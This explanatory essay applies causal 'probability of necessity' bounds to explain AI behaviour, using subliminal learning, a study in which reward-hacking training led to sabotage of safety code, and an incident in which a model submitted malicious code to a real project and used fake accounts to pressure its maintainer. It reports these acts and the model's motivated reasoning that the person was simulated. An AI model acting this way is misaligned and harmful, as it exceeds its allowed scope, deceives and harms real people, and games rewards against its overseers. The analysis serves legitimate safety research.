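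The quantity at issue is the *probability of necessity*. For a model, it is the chance that an output would not have occurred without the training in question, given that the training and the output both did occur. Let p₁ be the rate of the output with the training and p₀ the rate without it. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, show that if p₁ is at least as high as p₀, then:

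probability of necessity ≥ (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

Suppose a model edits the test in 40 percent of runs after a certain kind of training, and in 1 percent without it. If the model edits the test in a given run, the probability that it would not have done so without the training is at least (0.40 − 0.01) / 0.40 = 97.5 percent. If the rate without the training is 30 percent, this lower bound is only (0.40 − 0.30) / 0.40 = 25 percent.

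The second result still allows that the training probably made the difference. Suppose that on 100 occasions the model would edit the test 40 times with the training and 30 times without it. If those 30 occasions are all among the 40, the training made the difference to ten of the 40 edits, or a quarter. But the 30 might all be among the other 60 occasions, in which case the training made the difference to all 40 edits. The rates are the same in both cases, so the share of edits that depended on the training could be anything from 0.25 to 1.

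Tian and Pearl show that the lower figure is exact if training never prevents an output that would otherwise have occurred, a condition they call monotonicity. This assumption is often reasonable for diseases, since few toxic exposures protect anyone from the disease, but it is less reasonable for networks, because training that makes an output more likely in general could easily make it less likely on some prompts. The courts' rule follows from the same formula, since doubling the rate gives a bound of one half. Tian and Pearl call the rule a conservative version of "more probable than not", because a cause may have been necessary in most cases even where it less than doubles the risk.

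The bound assumes that whether a model got the training was independent of everything else that affects its output. Suppose a company gives extra safety training only to the models that cheated most in early tests. Even if the training helped, these models may still cheat more than the others, and a simple comparison would then suggest that safety training causes cheating. Researchers avoid this by starting from copies of the same model and choosing which copies get the training.

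Outsiders may not even know whether a developer used the training. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) considers the equivalent problem for a patient who may or may not have been exposed to something. It multiplies the probability of causation by the probability of exposure given that the patient responded. If an outsider thinks, after seeing the edit, there is an even chance the developer used the training, the figure of 0.975 falls to about 0.49.

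The bound also depends on which runs we count. Suppose the trained model edits the test 60 percent of the time on both halves of a set of prompts, while the other model does so 60 percent of the time on the first half and never on the second. Over the whole set the rates are 60 and 30 percent, so the bound is 0.5. But the bound is zero for an edit on the first half and one for an edit on the second. Unlike a doctor, who can't rerun a patient's life, researchers can easily get a more relevant rate by running both models thousands of times on the exact prompt that produced the edit.

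### Owls from numbers

Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, measured rates of this kind for a single answer. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the method. Researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to be obsessed with an animal and to continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then train another model, the student, on the teacher's numbers. Although the numbers contain no reference to the animal, the student sometimes acquires the teacher's obsession. One student with a cat-loving teacher answered a question about its favorite animal with "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

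In one of Cloud and colleagues' experiments the animal was the owl and the student was a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano. Before training on the numbers it named the owl as its favorite animal about 12 percent of the time, and afterwards over 60 percent of the time. With 60 percent as the rate, the bound is:

(0.60 − 0.12) / 0.60 = 0.80

So if the trained student answers "owl" on one occasion, there is at least an 80 percent chance that it would not have done so without this training. Students trained on numbers from a teacher with no special liking for owls did not show the same rise in preference for owls. This suggests that the teacher's obsession mattered, not just practice with numbers.

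An attribution graph for this answer might show which features raised the score of "owl", but not where those features came from. Reading the training data would not help much either, since it contains only numbers. To explain why this student answers "owl" when others do not, we have to know what produced the numbers, which is a fact about the training data's own history.

The case also separates two parts of Dretske's theory. The training is a structuring cause of the answer, but apparently not because it recruited some state of the student for indicating owls, since there were no owls in the training to indicate. Cloud and colleagues found that the effect generally required the teacher and the student to start from the same model, so the numbers probably carry traces of the teacher's weights that affect only a student with similar weights. A learning history can therefore explain an answer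 about owls without giving the model anything like a reason for it.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to the method of training. LoRA, a common technique, leaves a model's existing weights unchanged and trains a small number of additional ones. If the title is right, a full answer has to include how the developers adjusted the weights as well as what data they used. The bound of 0.80 is unaffected, because it compares the student with and without the whole procedure. But the details needed for a full answer may be unavailable in practice. The effect is reliable in models that people train through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI does not disclose the details of that procedure.

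### Training a model to cheat

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, November 2025) reports an Anthropic experiment on behavior worse than a harmless preference for owls. *Reward hacking* means getting the reward in training without doing the task, as when a model makes a test program stop early and report success. The researchers took a model that had learned to predict text, taught it about such tricks through specially written documents or instructions, and then rewarded it on real programming tasks that Anthropic knew could be cheated on. After the model learned to cheat, they tested it in situations that had nothing to do with earning that reward, and compared its results with those of differently trained models on the same tests.

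The model had acquired other bad habits that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for safety research, including a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 percent of runs. It also cooperated with malicious users and wrote about harmful goals in its private reasoning.

These are rates, and the experiment does not establish what caused any one attempt at sabotage. But the rates are enough to calculate the bound, because the researchers chose each model's training and kept the test prompts fixed. If a model without the cheating had attempted sabotage in 1 percent of runs, the bound for a single attempt would be 0.11 / 0.12, or about 0.92. Training also involves chance, such as the order of the examples, so two models with the same kind of training may behave differently. Comparing only a few models therefore leaves some doubt about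 whether the kind of training or chance made the difference.

Another part of the experiment helps show which feature of the training mattered. The researchers repeated the training with one change, an added line in the prompt that presented cheating as acceptable. The model still cheated in over 99 percent of cases, but its other misbehavior fell by 75 to 90 percent. This proportional fall is (p₁ − p₀) / p₁, so there is at least a 75 percent chance that a typical bad act by the first model would not have occurred if the training had included the extra line.

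It would therefore be misleading to say that the model sabotaged the code simply because training had rewarded it for cheating, since the second model got the same rewards for the same cheating. The description of cheating in the training prompt made much of the difference. This is a problem for any account that describes training only by which outputs were rewarded. The result fits Dretske's idea better, since he thought that the circumstances in which a reward arrives determine what an agent learns from it. But he was concerned with which state comes to control a movement, while here the same change affected many kinds of behavior that were not part of training.

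### The same draw under other weights

Rates don't show what would have happened on one particular occasion, even when they come from a single prompt. Chance enters a network's output only through the random draw, so a natural approach is to keep the draw fixed and change the weights. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) developed a way to do this in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*. An ordinary intervention, they note, shows what sort of text a changed model tends to write, whereas they ask what a particular text would have been if the same model had written it after the change.

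Unfortunately, the answer depends on what we mean by the same draw. Suppose that some extra training changes the probabilities of the next token after "Would you like a cup of":

| | With the training | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| **tea** | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| **coffee** | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| **cocoa** | 0.10 | 0.60 |

The trained model produces "coffee". As before, the program assigns each token an interval between 0 and 1, in the order of the table. The interval for "coffee" is 0.50 to 0.90 with the training and 0.10 to 0.40 without it. These intervals do not overlap, so any draw that produced "coffee" with the training would have produced a different token without it, and the probability of necessity is 1.

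Now suppose the program lists "coffee" first. Draws from 0 to 0.40 give "coffee" with the training, and draws from 0 to 0.30 give it without the training. Three quarters of the draws that gave "coffee" would have given it anyway, so the probability of necessity is 0.25. Changing only the order of the list has moved this probability from one end of the range that Tian and Pearl's bound allows to the other.

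Ravfogel and colleagues avoid dependence on the order by using the Gumbel-max trick. The program adds a separate random number to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. If the random numbers come from a Gumbel distribution, the program picks each token with exactly the probability the model assigns it. The random numbers behind an existing text are usually unknown, but the text limits what they could have been, since the total for "coffee" must have been higher than the totals for "tea" and "cocoa". The algorithm chooses random numbers that fit the text, then runs the changed model with them.

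For the cup of coffee, this gives a third answer. To find the chance that the same random numbers produce "coffee" with both sets of weights, we divide each token's probability by that of "coffee", once with the training and once without, and keep the larger result. This gives 1.25 for "tea", 1 for "coffee" and 2 for "cocoa". Then:

P("coffee" both times) = 1 / (1.25 + 1 + 2) ≈ 0.235

The trained model produces "coffee" 40 percent of the time. In about 59 percent of those cases, it would have produced "coffee" without the training too, so the probability of necessity is about 0.41.

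Counting outputs can't show which of these answers is correct, because each token appears equally often under all three programs. Tian and Pearl make the general point that such probabilities depend on how causes produce their effects, as well as how often they do. If an engineer knows which program ran and has saved the random numbers, she can rerun it with other weights and get a definite answer. But that answer may depend on the order of a vocabulary list, and it is hard to see how that order could bear on whether training explains the word. The problem is much smaller when the rates are far apart. With rates of 40 and 1 percent, every way of modeling the draw gives a figure between 0.975 and 1.

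In a longer text, once a single token changes, the model continues from a different text, so the same random numbers may produce a quite different continuation. Reusing them still preserves some resemblance to the original. *Gumbel Machine* (2026), which applies the technique to students' writing, reports that recovered random numbers can be used to adjust how closely a new text resembles the original.

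People may also want to know which training documents were responsible for an output. Removing a document and retraining would test its effect, but doing this for every document would take far too much computation. Influence functions estimate the effect by calculating how slightly more emphasis on a document would have changed the model's weights, and how that change would have altered the output's probability. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse et al., 2023) applied the method to models with up to 52 billion weights and found that a typical output was influenced by many documents rather than a handful. Because the method estimates a change in probability, it does not show whether the output would have occurred without the document. If thousands of documents each contributed a little, the output would almost certainly have occurred if any one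 of them had been removed, though perhaps not if all of them had been.

### An attack during a security test

An investigation into one incident shows how much people can explain without the training history. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but it also had access to the real internet. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project, then created several fake accounts to press the project's maintainer, a real person, to accept it. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute allows internet access and disables some safety filters in such tests to find out what models can do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned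 actions in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5.

*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that the attack did no real harm and explains why the institute still wanted to know how the model's failure to respect its limits had contributed. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes the technical work. Some of its findings come from changing the scenario for the same model, and others from giving the same scenarios to different models.

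During the attack, Mythos 5 described the maintainer as a "persona", part of the simulation. An obvious explanation is that it attacked because it thought the maintainer was simulated. To test this, the researchers went back to the moment before the model submitted the code. On long tasks, a summary replaces the earlier part of the record, and they edited this summary to include evidence that the maintainer was a real person and the internet was real. Then they let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the internet.

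Even with 16 edits supplying this evidence, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. Yet when the researchers stopped and asked it directly, about four edits were enough for it to answer more often than not that the attack would harm real people and was out of scope. If the attack had depended on a mistake about the maintainer, correcting the mistake should have made the attack less common. But the model's assessment may have changed as it worked. Järviniemi and colleagues found that the further it got with the task, the more often it answered that the maintainer was simulated, although it had no new evidence for this. So its answer at the start may not show what guided it later.

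A stronger change did have an effect. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary with 16 edits, the model attacked in only 3 of 25 runs. The bound and the upper limit coincide here because the model attacked every time without the section. If we take these rates at face value, there is an 88 percent chance that an attack in a run without the section would not have happened with it. This explains single acts using only the model's input, without requiring any knowledge of its training.

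The researchers also wrote 100 new simulated scenarios and gave them to eight models. They counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the test:

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
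| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

Because all the models got the same scenarios, the bound applies to replacing one model with another. If Mythos 5 attacked in one of these runs, there is at least a 99.5 percent chance that its successor, Mythos 5.1, would not have attacked in the same run, since (0.60 − 0.003) / 0.60 = 0.995. This is strong evidence that something about Mythos 5 explains the attacks. The two models may differ in many ways, so the result does not show which difference is responsible. Applying it to the real attack in July also assumes that the simulations are similar enough to that case.

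The newer Anthropic models are much quicker to suspect a test of their conduct than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in its reasoning in only 2 percent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot tell whether the newer models would behave better outside a test or merely recognize one. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether test recognition or improved training explains the difference. The disagreement is probably about what training changed, since a model's readiness to suspect a test presumably comes from training too.

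Comparing models also helped explain the bad reasoning. Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, although a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. The researchers identified 15 kinds of invalid argument like this one, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability does not explain them. Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of "motivated reasoning", probably aimed at finishing the task.

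None of these findings relied on the training history. The researchers suspect that training favored models that reason their way to whatever conclusion lets them complete a task, but they call their evidence indirect because they don't know how Anthropic trained the model. Anthropic could more easily get this information, though much of its own assessment also studies transcripts. One chapter covers the most serious run, and another covers the other eight.

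The missing history could matter a great deal to what the model's statements about the maintainer were *for*. If the suspicion is right, training reinforced statements like "the maintainer is simulated" because they were followed by completed tasks, whether or not anyone was simulated. On Dretske's theory, the state behind such a statement would then not have the function of indicating that someone is simulated, and it would be wrong to say that the model attacked because it believed this. Developers could test the suspicion in the way that MacDiarmid and colleagues tested the effects of cheating. They would train two copies of a model on the same tasks, but withhold the reward from one copy whenever it finished a task by relying on a convenient falsehood, and then give both copies the summary with 16 edits.
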